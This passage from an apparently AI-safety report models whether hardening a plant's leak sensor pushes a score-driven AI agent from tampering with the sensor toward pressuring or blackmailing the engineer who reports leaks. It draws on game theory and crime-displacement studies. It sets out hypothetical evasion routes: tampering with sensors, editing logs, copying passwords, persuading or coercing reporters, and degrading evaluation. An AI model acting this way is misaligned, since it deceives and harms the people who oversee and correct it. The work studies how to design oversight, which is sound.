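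Under an *either-channel rule*, the manager acts if the sensor or the engineer signals a leak. An agent that does nothing escapes only if both miss the leak, which happens 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4), so its expected loss is 96. Tampering with the sensor alone lowers the expected loss to 70 (60 + 10), because the engineer can still report. Pressuring the engineer alone raises it to 110 (90 + 20), because the sensor still works. Doing both stops both signals and lowers it to 30, so the agent does both. Once the company hardens the sensor, the agent can only do nothing, for a loss of 96, or pressure the engineer, for a loss of 110. It does nothing, so hardening the sensor also protects the engineer.

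Under a *both-channels rule*, the manager acts only if the sensor and the engineer both signal a leak, which happens 54% of the time. The agent can stop the manager from acting by silencing either one. Before hardening, it tampers with the sensor because it loses only 10 by doing so. After hardening, it would lose 20 by pressuring the engineer or an expected 54 by doing nothing, so it pressures the engineer. Pressure replaces tampering one for one, which is full displacement.

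A company might instead deduct 50 points for a sensor alarm and another 50 for an engineer's report. The engineer's silence is then worth 30 points to the agent whatever happens to the sensor. That is more than the 20 it loses by applying pressure, so it pressures the engineer both before and after hardening. Pressure's share of all misconduct rises from half to all, which is only a composition shift.

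| Manager's rule | Do nothing | Tamper only | Pressure only | Tamper and pressure | Choice before hardening | Choice after | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-channel | 96 | 70 | 110 | 30 | Tamper and pressure | Nothing | −100% |
| Both-channels | 54 | 10 | 20 | 30 | Tamper | Pressure | 100% |
| Separate penalties | 75 | 40 | 65 | 30 | Tamper and pressure | Pressure | 0 |
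| Either-channel, weak sensor | 72 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Tamper and pressure | Pressure | 0 |

In the last row, the sensor catches only 30% of leaks, so sealing it does not help the engineer. She is still the main threat to the agent's score.

### What the engineer's silence is worth

In all four cases, pressuring the engineer is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from correction by more than 20 points. Let s be the probability that a working sensor signals the leak. Under the either-channel rule, the engineer's silence matters only when the sensor misses the leak, so it is worth 100 × 0.6 × (1 − s). That is 6 points with the good sensor and 42 with the weak one, and pressure is worthwhile only if the sensor catches fewer than two thirds of leaks. Under the both-channels rule, her silence matters only when the sensor signals the leak, so it is worth 100 × 0.6 × s, or 54 points with the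 good sensor.

Tampering has the same effect as setting s to zero. Hardening the good sensor therefore lowers the value of the engineer's silence from 60 to 6 under the either-channel rule, but raises it from 0 to 54 under the both-channels rule.

Economists would call the two routes complements in the either-channel case and substitutes in the both-channels case. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the usual definition in terms of costs, where two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. At the plant, effort on one route doesn't change the cost of the other, but the manager's rule makes the benefit of each route depend on the other.

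The assumption that the sensor and the engineer err independently matters little. The good sensor misses only 10% of leaks, so under the either-channel rule the engineer's silence is worth at most 10 points, however her errors relate to the sensor's. Under the both-channels rule, her silence is worth at least 50 points, because at least half of all leaks must be detected by both her and the sensor.

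The number of points the agent loses by pressuring the engineer matters far more. If it falls from 20 to 5, the agent pressures her even under the either-channel rule with a hardened sensor, because her silence saves it 6. A language model can write a persuasive message with almost no effort, so 20 may be much too high for influence, though perhaps not for blackmail, which is riskier. If persuasion is that easy, the sensor needs a very high detection rate as well as a seal. At 99% detection, her silence is worth only 0.6 points.

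The sensor also has to detect the same problems as the engineer. If she notices a corroded valve that no instrument measures, s is zero for that problem. Her silence is then worth 60 under the either-channel rule, whether or not the company has sealed anything.

### Partial hardening, and the price of honest work

Hardening often makes tampering more difficult without making it impossible. In this model, the agent switches from tampering to pressuring people under the both-channels rule once the cost of tampering exceeds 20. Under the either-channel rule, it keeps doing both until the cost exceeds 76. Raising the cost from 10 to 50 would therefore cause the full shift to pressure under the first rule and provide no protection under the second.

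The agent can also do what the company wanted and prevent the leak. It will do so if prevention costs less than the loss it would otherwise expect. Under the either-channel rule, hardening raises that limit from 30 to 96, which greatly strengthens the incentive for honest maintenance. Under the both-channels rule, the limit rises only from 10 to 20. If preventing the leak costs 15, hardening still leads the agent to do the maintenance, and the engineer is safe. If it costs 25, the agent pressures her instead. Hardening is therefore most likely to shift pressure onto a person when honest work is costly and that person can block or enable the correction.

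### Why a careful manager might require confirmation

False alarms can make the both-channels rule sensible, even though it looks reckless in the table. Suppose leaks occur on one day in 1,000. Stopping the line costs the company 10, and missing a leak costs 100, so the manager should stop the line if the chance of a leak exceeds 10%. The sensor gives a false alarm on 5% of safe days, and the engineer mistakenly reports a leak on 1% of them.

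The chance of a leak is about 0.7% if only the sensor signals, about 0.6% if only the engineer reports, and 52% if both do. A manager who has done the calculation will wait for both, so the agent can prevent a correction by suppressing either one. Waiting for both is optimal only as long as nobody is trying to suppress the signals.

A more accurate sensor can change the manager's rule for stopping the line. If the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, an unconfirmed sensor alarm means a 27% chance of a leak, and the manager can stop the line without waiting for the engineer. Her report on its own still isn't enough, so the agent gains nothing by silencing her. Sealing the sensor against tampering does not by itself reduce false alarms, and reducing them may protect the engineer more than sealing the sensor does.

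### When the agent can't do everything

So far, the agent could use both routes if that was worthwhile. If it has time for only one, hardening can cause displacement where there was none before. Under separate penalties, the agent would choose tampering (40) over pressure (65). After hardening, it would choose pressure (65) over doing nothing (75). The engineer now comes under pressure only because the company hardened the sensor, even though her silence is worth exactly as much as before.

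This is a case of a general result in the economics of employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks. Attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others, so an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by cutting the rewards for competing tasks. Hardening a sensor cuts the reward for tampering with it, which unintentionally encourages the agent to pressure people instead.

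Pressure can also replace only part of the tampering that hardening prevents. Suppose the first hour of tampering is worth 10 points to the agent, the first hour of pressure is worth 8, and each further hour on a route is worth one point less. Each additional hour also loses the agent as many points as the total hours it has already spent on both routes. Treating hours as continuous, the agent spends 4 hours on tampering and 2 on pressure, because another hour on either would then gain 6 points and lose 6. If hardening makes tampering impossible, the agent spends 4 hours on pressure. Tampering falls by 4 hours and pressure rises by 2, so the displacement ratio is 50%.

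Holmstrom and Milgrom's own examples concern measures that distort honest work. In one, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus entirely on the deadline. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract in their model pays a fixed wage, even when punctuality can be measured well.

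The equivalent at the plant is to reduce what the agent loses when it is corrected. If it loses 25 points instead of 100, its expected loss under the both-channels rule is 13.5 points, and using 20 points to pressure a person is no longer worthwhile after hardening. But the agent then has little reason to prevent leaks either. The fixed wage works for the contractor because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some good work without being paid extra for it. Whether an AI agent does so depends on its training.

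Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI agents and include that dependence as a number. Their agent has a finite budget of effort and works on N aspects of quality, of which the evaluation covers only K. For an aspect that matters to the designers with weight w and earns reward with weight r, the agent's effective weight is

λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

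Here λ is the degree to which the agent is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designers' real aims. If the plant scores leaks but not honesty towards staff, and λ is 0.5, the agent gives that honesty half the weight the company does. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into what nobody measures. Neglecting honesty still falls short of blackmail. They also concede that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured aspect improves an unmeasured one. For example, an agent that learned to keep truthful logs might also be more truthful with the engineer.

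They also argue that extra tools make the gap worse. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and the tools in any pair may interact in ways that need checking. If evaluation resources grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that evaluation covers falls towards zero. A plant agent that gains access to email, the shift rota and personnel files has new ways to reach the engineer, and a better leak sensor covers none of them.

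Wang and Huang conjecture that, below some level of capability, an agent puts all its effort into production, although it favours what the evaluation measures. Above that level, further production brings less and less, and the agent gains by putting some effort into making the evaluation itself less effective. They have only a partial proof, and they have in mind agents that degrade evaluation by producing output that evaluators struggle to assess. If the conjecture holds, though, the total effort directed at overseers is not fixed, and a more capable agent could tamper more and apply more pressure at the same time, which a model with a fixed effort budget would miss.

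### When the engineer reports the pressure

Pressuring the engineer can backfire, because she may report the attempt. Let q be the probability that she does, and suppose the manager then corrects the agent without asking for further evidence. Under the both-channels rule with a hardened sensor, the agent's expected loss is 20 + 100q if it pressures her and 54 if it does nothing. Hardening the sensor therefore no longer shifts pressure onto the engineer once q exceeds 34%.

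Reporting pressure deters the agent only if the report has consequences. Davis and colleagues (1990) cite an earlier study in which 63% of intimidated witnesses told criminal justice officials about the threats. The officials mostly responded by warning the defendants, and nobody was arrested for the intimidation. At that reporting rate, the penalty for each reported attempt would have to be at least 54 points to deter the agent, and a warning probably wouldn't be enough. If the manager also wants corroboration for complaints of pressure, a complaint from the person being pressured has no effect on its own. Logs that preserve the agent's messages could supply it, in which case hardening the logs would protect her directly.

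A threat also has to be credible. In an economic model of witness intimidation, O'Flaherty and Sethi (2010) find that when testimony becomes more valuable, criminals have a stronger incentive to threaten witnesses, but their threats become less credible. Threats may still increase enough to offset the greater value of the testimony. At the plant, an agent that the manager will shut down as soon as the engineer reports may be unable to carry out its threat. Persuasion doesn't depend on carrying out a threat, so the agent could shift pressure onto people without coercing them.

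This calculation omits the engineer's own choice. She considers possible retaliation when deciding whether to report, a decision the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel have modelled as a game.

### Series and parallel systems

Researchers who study attacks on infrastructure distinguish two kinds of system that closely match the two rules. The defender must protect every component in a *series* or *weakest-link* system, but only one in a *parallel* or *best-shot* system. The both-channels rule makes the manager's knowledge a series system, because the manager won't act if either the sensor or the engineer is lost. The either-channel rule makes it a parallel system.

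*Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) models a defender and an attacker who can each invest in every component. In one version, a component defended with effort t and attacked with effort T survives with probability t / (t + T). If the attacker matches the defender's effort on both the sensor and the engineer, each channel survives half the time. The manager then has both channels 25% of the time and at least one 75% of the time. Perfectly hardening the sensor raises these figures to 50% and 100%. In a series system, where the manager needs both channels, the outcome then depends entirely on whether the engineer's channel survives.

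Hausken calls the attacker's freedom to choose among components a substitution effect. It benefits the attacker in series systems and the defender in parallel ones. Even in a series system, an attacker may gain nothing if attacks are inefficient enough and small advantages in effort are decisive. Similarly, pressure in the plant model is never worthwhile if its cost exceeds 54.

In Kovenock and Roberson's *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2010), the attacker also decides how many targets to attack, and whoever commits more force to a target wins it. The attacker attacks every target in a parallel network but only one in a series network. This matches the agent's choices before hardening in the first two rows of the table.

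The formulas also show how much the arrangement of channels matters to each side. Suppose hiding the leak is worth 100 to the agent and finding out is worth 100 to the manager. With two channels in series, the agent's expected net gain is 50 and the manager's is zero. With the same two channels in parallel, the manager's is 50 and the agent's is zero, and half the time the agent doesn't attack. The model assumes both sides move at once, so the attacker can't see which target the defender has strengthened. An agent that can inspect the seal before it acts can avoid that target.

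In some earlier models, the attacker of a series system attacks every target rather than just one when extra effort improves the odds of success without guaranteeing it. The plant model behaves similarly if each route works only half the time and the agent loses 200 if corrected. Under the both-channels rule, the agent's expected losses are then 108 for doing nothing, 64 for tampering, 74 for pressure and 57 for both. The agent uses both routes before hardening and only pressure afterwards, so the displacement becomes a composition shift. In the laboratory experiments of *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, however, attackers struck at most one target even when the theory predicted attacks on all of them. That supports simple substitution, at least for human attackers.

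Cybersecurity usually assumes a series system. In the standard case, as *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes it, an attacker needs one vulnerability and the defender has to secure them all. The worry that a blocked agent will find another way in rests on the same assumption. That assumption holds in a plant where the manager needs confirmation before stopping the line, but not in one where any single honest signal stops it.

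### Why information that helps the manager can hurt the agent

The manager could remove the motive for pressure by ignoring the engineer and relying on the sensor alone. This is usually a mistake, because free information cannot lower a rational decision-maker's expected value. I. J. Good published a proof of this theorem in 1967, but the idea is older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note.

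The proof rests on one inequality. For each possible observation k and each act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of the observation multiplied by the expected value of the act given that observation. A person who observes first can choose the best act for each k. A person who doesn't must choose one act for all of them. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

because the informed person could always choose the same act every time and do no worse. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the observation.

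Suppose an older plant has no sensor, leaks occur on one day in ten, and the costs to the company are as before. Stopping every day and never stopping both cost an average of 10 per day. If the engineer reports 60% of leaks, with no false alarms, the manager stops the plant on the 6% of days with a report, which costs 0.6 on average, and misses leaks on another 4% of days, which costs 4. The engineer's reports therefore cut the expected daily cost from 10 to 4.6.

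The reports make the agent worse off. If the manager would never stop the line without them, the agent loses nothing when there are no reports. With reports, it faces correction on 6% of days, for an average loss of 6 points. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies to the person who chooses. The manager uses the reports to make a better choice for the company, which need not be better for the agent.

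*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general condition for when one party gains by informing another. If the first party's payoff is a concave function of the other's belief, revealing nothing is best, and if it is convex, revealing everything is best. If it is neither, revealing selected information can be best. In the paper's main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, she always acquits, and with full evidence, she convicts 30%. A prosecutor who designs the investigation to clear only some of the innocent can get convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows how it was designed.

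The manager's default therefore affects what the agent stands to gain. If leaks occurred on 20% of days, a manager with no other information would stop the line every day, so silencing the engineer would leave the agent worse off. A perfectly accurate report would let the line run on 80% of days. A slanted report that passed every safe day and just under half of the leaking days would let the line run on 89% of days, because the chance of a leak on a day that passed would be exactly 10%. The agent would then benefit most from an engineer who is slightly too reassuring. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result once it is known, so an agent that can do so has more options than the prosecutor in their example.

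Good's theorem has conditions, and an agent that responds to being watched can violate them. Skyrms lists the main ones in *The Value of Knowledge*: the observation must be free, it must not change the facts that matter to the decision, and the decision-maker must expect to learn from it correctly and then choose the best act. In his example of an observation that changes the facts, the comedian Costello lights a match to make sure it is dry, which uses it up. At the plant, the manager's willingness to listen can prompt the agent to pressure the engineer. The pressure changes what she reports and may harm her, so her information is no longer free.

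Some philosophers doubt the theorem even without an adversary. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, imagine an unmarked clock with 60 possible hand positions, which you can read only to within one position. You can bet on odd or even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so it would have been better not to look. The argument depends on the disputed claim that you can't tell exactly what your evidence is.

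Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that if moving first is an advantage, the second player can be worse off for seeing the first player's move. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that such examples compare two different games. If both are part of one larger game and only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off at equilibrium. A reporting line that the manager adds without changing what the agent knows would meet this condition. If the agent finds out about the line, its information has changed too, and Neyman's result no longer guarantees that the manager won't be worse off.

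## How often do offenders move when a target is hardened, and do they turn to people?

The plant model shows how hardening a sensor could push an agent towards the engineer, but its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The largest body of evidence on that question concerns human offenders. Criminologists have spent decades checking whether locks, cameras and police patrols only move crime elsewhere, as critics have long argued. They find signs of displacement in about a quarter of their checks, and where they can measure its size, it usually cancels only part of the benefit. But nearly half of those checks are for movement from one place to another, and few are for offenders turning to a person when they could no longer attack a thing.

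### Six kinds of displacement

Suppose a town fits better locks to the houses on one estate. A burglar might respond by breaking into houses on the next estate (spatial displacement), coming at a different hour (temporal), burgling the local shops (target), climbing in through an upstairs window (tactical) or taking up shoplifting (offence displacement). The burglar might also give up, and someone who already has a key, such as a cleaner, might start stealing instead, which criminologists call perpetrator displacement.

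Suppose the agent at the plant could no longer recalibrate the leak sensor. Editing the log instead would be a change of target. Misleading the engineer would be a change of tactics, because the agent would still be hiding the same leak. Pressure on reporters is therefore closest to tactical displacement, although blackmail would also be a different offence.

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to change the offender, and hardening a sensor is a measure of this type. Guerette and Bowers drew 574 observations from the evaluations, each a check for one kind of displacement or diffusion of benefits. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. *The Evidence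 on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of these checks.

| Kind | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

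Displacement and diffusion look equally common overall only because so many of the checks are spatial. In the other 300 checks, displacement is more common, at 28% against 17% for diffusion. An agent that turns from a sensor to an engineer isn't changing location, so the non-spatial checks are more relevant, and they are less reassuring than the totals criminologists usually quote. There are also few of them, and the table has no row for perpetrators. Even if all 49 tactical checks were independent, 11 positive results would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%.

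These percentages don't measure how much crime moved. Guerette and Bowers had only 13 studies with enough data to compare spatial displacement with the amount of crime prevented. When displacement occurred in those studies, it tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

The counts are also less reliable than their precision suggests. The Center explains in *Appendix A* that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support a confident answer, and a few reported a result without data.

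Offenders can also take time to change tactics. In one scheme, after gates closed off the alleys behind a group of houses, burglars began to enter through the front more often, but not immediately. Burglary as a whole still fell substantially. Evaluators who stopped early would have credited the gates with the fall and missed the change in tactics.

### What later reviews add

Recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, compare the change in crime near a treated area with the change in a comparison area by means of a relative incident rate ratio:

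RIRR = (a × d) / (b × c)

To test for displacement, researchers can divide the number of crimes in a nearby area before the target was hardened by the number after, then divide the result by the same ratio for a comparison area. If crime in the nearby area drops from 100 to 80 while the comparison area stays at 100, the final ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 points to diffusion, and a ratio below 1 points to displacement.

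*Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024) covers 56 studies of police efforts against problems such as public drunkenness, visible drug dealing and abandoned buildings. Of the 30 tests in those studies for side effects nearby, three found only displacement, 14 only diffusion, three both and ten neither. Pooling the 22 tests with enough data gives a ratio of 1.24 for areas next to the treated ones, which is clear evidence of diffusion. That ratio means crime fell by about 19%, not the 24% Braga reports. In the example above, a fall of 20% gave a ratio of 1.25.

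Crime might also move further than the next few streets, so Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, examined measures that covered larger areas, such as neighbourhoods and whole cities. They found 43 studies, none randomized. The 20 they could pool showed a significant drop in crime, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, looked across 17 systematic reviews of place-based prevention and concluded that it doesn't substantially displace crime to nearby areas. Some of these reviews pool the same evaluations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 17 independent findings would be.

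Many evaluators also don't look for displacement. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (2020), by Hinkle, Weisburd and colleagues, included 34 studies, but only eight supplied the data needed to calculate it. If researchers are more likely to publish when a measure succeeds without side effects, the missing results could be worse than the published ones.

A review by CREST Research, a British centre for research on security threats, found some form of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, or 55%. This is higher than the other figures, probably mostly because it counts studies instead of checks. The evaluations that Guerette and Bowers reviewed averaged between five and six checks each. If every check had an independent 26% chance of finding displacement, about four fifths of the studies would find it at least once. The CREST review also found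 diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that measured it, perhaps partly because researchers measured it mainly where they expected it.

*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that more intense policing and city services in Bogotá deterred more crime on the streets that received them, but that in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. A 2019 version of the paper ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%, although it also found signs of a 5% citywide fall in homicide and rape. Property crime seemed to move most easily. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion.

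### Burglars, opportunists and persistent optimizers

The suggestion from Bogotá matches the Center's account of who switches. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely than opportunists to look for a substitute, and more willing to learn new skills. Many offenders are opportunists. In interviews Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43% of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

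Offenders also face practical obstacles to moving. They prefer places and methods they know, and some have limited time. While they scout new territory or learn a new technique, they commit fewer crimes. These obstacles would be smaller for an agent built on a large language model. The same model that edits a log can write a persuasive message, so the agent wouldn't need to learn a new skill before approaching the engineer.

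Some of the diffusion also occurs because offenders may not know exactly where a new prevention programme applies, so they overestimate the risk in places it doesn't cover. An agent that has read the plant's technical documentation could know exactly which instruments the company has sealed. It would then have no reason to act as if the seals protected the engineer too.

A particular agent may still behave more like the casual thief. If training has taught it one way to tamper with a sensor, rather than a general habit of searching for whatever raises its score, it may not try another once that one is blocked. A persistent optimizer is an extreme case, and experiments are needed to show how closely real agents resemble it.

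One counterexample suggests that displacement depends on motives as well as opportunities. Among 383 zones around the target areas of the New Deal for Communities, a British community development programme, evaluators found spatial diffusion in 23% and spatial displacement in 2%. They found offence diffusion in 21–25% of the zones and offence displacement in at most 5%. A broad programme may give people less reason to offend, whereas a lock only makes one offence harder. The nearest equivalent at the plant would be changing what the agent is trying to achieve.

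The Center also warns that displacement can be undetectable if offenders switch to crimes that victims seldom report. Pressure on reporters is hard to detect for the same reason. Criminologists who compare burglary figures in neighbouring streets face this problem less, so the 26% figure is a poor forecast of how often an agent would turn to people. Cases in which security improved around an object, and people held the remaining means of access, are a closer comparison.

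### Immobilizers and the owner's keys

An engine immobilizer blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief can't start the car by joining wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, Van Ours and Vollaard (2013) used this rule as a natural experiment in the Netherlands, comparing thefts of cars built before and after the change, model by model, from 1995 to 2008. This helped separate the effect of the rule, which applied only to new cars, from general trends in crime.

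They estimated that the device reduced car theft by about 50% on average, after subtracting the extra thefts of older, unprotected cars, which were substantial during the first ten years. They found no shift to motorcycle theft. *The engine immobiliser*, the later journal version, lowers the estimate to 40%. It puts the cost of preventing one theft at 1,700 euros, because 34 cars needed the device at 50 euros each.

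The main rival explanation is that cars built after 1998 had other improvements too. Van Ours and Vollaard reply that nothing else spread so suddenly. Central locking, for example, spread less than half as fast.

Evidence from other countries supports them. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a report for the British Home Office, estimated the year when half of all cars in each of seven countries had immobilizers. Most of the countries reached that point in 2000, but the United States and Canada took until 2006. In the Netherlands, recorded thefts fell by 5% in the five years before that point and by 44% in the five years after. The same pattern appeared in the United States six years later than in Europe, with falls of 2% and then 34%.

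England and Wales is a weaker case. Vehicle crime peaked there in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilizers, and burglary rose and fell at about the same time. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in thefts of vehicles to immobilizers.

The remaining thieves needed the key, so they took it from showrooms, restaurant coats, changing rooms and homes. Morgan and colleagues report that some switched to more harmful methods, including robbery and burglary for car keys. In Sandwell, in the English West Midlands, burglaries in which the thief also stole a car rose from 42 in 1999 to 119 in 2003, while car thefts without a burglary fell by 34%. Police recorded about 14,100 vehicle thefts over the period, so if the decline was steady, there were roughly 1,150 fewer a year by the end. Seventy-seven extra burglaries for 1,150 fewer thefts gives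 a rough displacement ratio of 7%.

The true ratio could be higher, because other causes also reduced car theft. If immobilizers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the local decline, and for all the extra burglaries, the ratio would be between 13% and 27%. Total harm would still fall unless a burglary for car keys was at least four to eight times as harmful as an ordinary car theft. The figures had no comparison area, so a general increase in burglary for valuable cars could also explain some of the extra burglaries.

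The change looks much more dramatic when measured in shares of thefts. By 2013/14, thieves used the key in 46% of car thefts, according to *Almost half of all car thefts involve a stolen key* (2016), an article on the British motoring website Honest John about the Home Office report. In 1995, forcing the lock accounted for 65%. But Morgan and colleagues put vehicle crime in 2013/14 at only 22% of its 1995 level. If car theft fell at the same rate, every 100 thefts in 1995 had become 22, about ten of which involved the key. Thefts with keys had therefore increased only if they made up fewer than ten of the original 100. The rest of the apparent change came from the fall in other thefts.

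The same caution applies to Merseyside, in north-west England. Carden, a senior officer in the local police, reports in *Car Key Burglaries* that such burglaries made up 13.3% of all burglaries there in 2010, but that recorded burglary had fallen by 31.5% since 2005/06. Carden also mentions under-reporting and inconsistent definitions.

In the car case, thieves mostly turned from the car to another object, the key, though the case is often described as thieves turning from machines to people. A burglar who takes a key from a hallway table doesn't need to persuade or threaten anyone, and keeping the key in a locked drawer would help prevent the theft. The direct equivalent of coercing the engineer is carjacking, which remained very rare in the Netherlands, according to van Ours and Vollaard. At the plant, the equivalent of stealing the key might be copying the engineer's password, which would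 let the agent alter a protected record without contacting her.

Thieves also went back to attacking the car itself. About ten years after the device appeared, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. A strong seal can therefore divert attackers towards people only until they learn to defeat it.

### Port employees in Rotterdam

Of the 69 studies in the CREST Research review, only one found perpetrator displacement. After the port of Rotterdam introduced security measures and changed its physical layout, employees of port companies and government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking. They helped organized criminals by bypassing security checks, passing on information or providing access cards.

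This case is more like an agent trying to influence people than car-key burglary is, because the smugglers needed someone's cooperation. A fence or card reader has to let staff in, so the harder it is for strangers to get past, the more smugglers gain from an employee's help. Similarly, if a company seals a leak sensor but lets the engineer mark its alarms as false, her cooperation becomes more valuable to the agent.

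The case is weak evidence that tighter security caused smugglers to recruit employees. CREST Research describes a change in who took part, but doesn't compare the port with another or estimate how much cocaine got through before and after. A larger cocaine trade could have increased the demand for insiders even without new security. Investigators may also have started to notice employees who were already helping smugglers. Even if the security measures did cause the recruitment, their net effect could be favourable, because corrupting an employee is slower and riskier than climbing a fence.

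Another result in the same review shows how hard it is to identify a shift to people. After households received devices to prevent burglary, one study recorded increases in robbery and theft from the person, but also in vehicle and bicycle theft. Burglars may have switched to a mix of the remaining targets, human or not, or all these crimes may have been rising for an unrelated reason.

### Airports and embassies

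Terrorist groups resemble a persistent optimizer more than burglars do, because they have a lasting aim and can plan for years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler compared the number of transnational attacks before and after several security measures between 1968 and 1988. Their statistical model allowed a change in one type of attack to affect the others. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations increased.

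Only the embassy result fits the question well. An official away from a fortified compound is an easier target than the building, just as the engineer may be an easier target than a sealed sensor. A move from hijacking to kidnapping fits less well because hijackers already took people hostage, so the setting changed more than the target.

The comparison is over time, without a similar group of unprotected airports or embassies to compare against. In February 1973, weeks after American airports began screening all passengers, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which could account for part of the fall in hijackings. Embassy security improved in stages, so its effects are harder to date, and assassinations could have risen for political reasons. The net effect depends on how one weighs a killing against an attack on a building.

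### Banks and their customers

Two cases the Center cites suggest that displacement is not common even in financial crime, where its own reasoning predicts it should be, because offenders want money and have many other ways to get it. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines clearly decreased, and there was no evidence that offenders moved to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, again with no evidence of a shift to a range of other crimes.

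Neither case is recent enough to settle what happens when fraudsters can contact customers cheaply from anywhere. A fraudster who can't get past a bank's login checks can instead phone the account holder, pretend to be the bank and talk them into transferring the money. The checks work as designed, but they don't stop the fraud because the real customer passes them. This is very similar to an agent leaving a hardened sensor alone and convincing the engineer that nothing is wrong.

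Still, growth in such scams wouldn't prove that stronger login checks caused it. Instant transfers leave less time to stop a payment, and cheap calls and messages let fraudsters approach far more people. Both would make persuasion more profitable even if banks' technical security had never improved. A better test would follow the immobilizer studies by comparing banks or countries that introduced stronger checks at different times. If the checks push fraudsters towards customers, scams should rise earlier where the checks arrived earlier. Researchers could then compare the losses from those scams with the losses from account break-ins that the checks prevented.

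## What happens in institutions when records become hard to falsify?

Police commanders, truck drivers and company accountants resemble the plant's agent more than burglars do. They work inside the system that measures them, and after an overseer hardens one record they still have to meet the same target. Studies of such insiders find a good deal of substitution, some of it nearly complete. In most of the measured cases, however, insiders replace one falsehood with another instead of pressuring the people who report. The best evidence of such pressure comes from the New York police, but nobody measured whether hardening the records caused it.

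### Campbell's law

In 1976 the social psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more decisions depend on a quantitative indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He took the evidence for this seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

Campbell's law predicts how strong the temptation to corrupt a measure will be, but not whether people will do it by corrupting records or by influencing other people. One of Campbell's examples is a police force judged by the share of crimes it solves. Its officers can put off recording a complaint until they have solved the case, which is hard to check because there is no other record of the complaint. They can also offer a burglar caught in the act a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, including some he may not have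 committed. Both tactics raise the share of solved crimes, though the first corrupts a record and the second influences a person.

Campbell also noted that Chicago had elaborate precautions for counting votes and very few for the census, yet people trusted the census more. He thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. Organizations tend to put their safeguards where the stakes are highest, so finding a lot of misconduct around a well-protected record doesn't show that the protection caused it.

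### New York under CompStat

The New York Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. It combines up-to-date crime figures and maps with regular meetings at which senior officers question precinct commanders about local crime. The most important figures cover seven "index" crimes: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny and car theft. A commander whose figures rise may be humiliated in front of colleagues and lose a promotion or a command.

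A commander can lower the crime count without preventing any crime. Officers can alter a report, for example by valuing stolen goods below the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny. They can also decline to write a report or persuade the victim not to make one. In this report's terms, headquarters is the overseer, the victim is a reporter, and altering or omitting a crime report is sensor tampering. Persuading the victim not to complain is pressure on a reporter.

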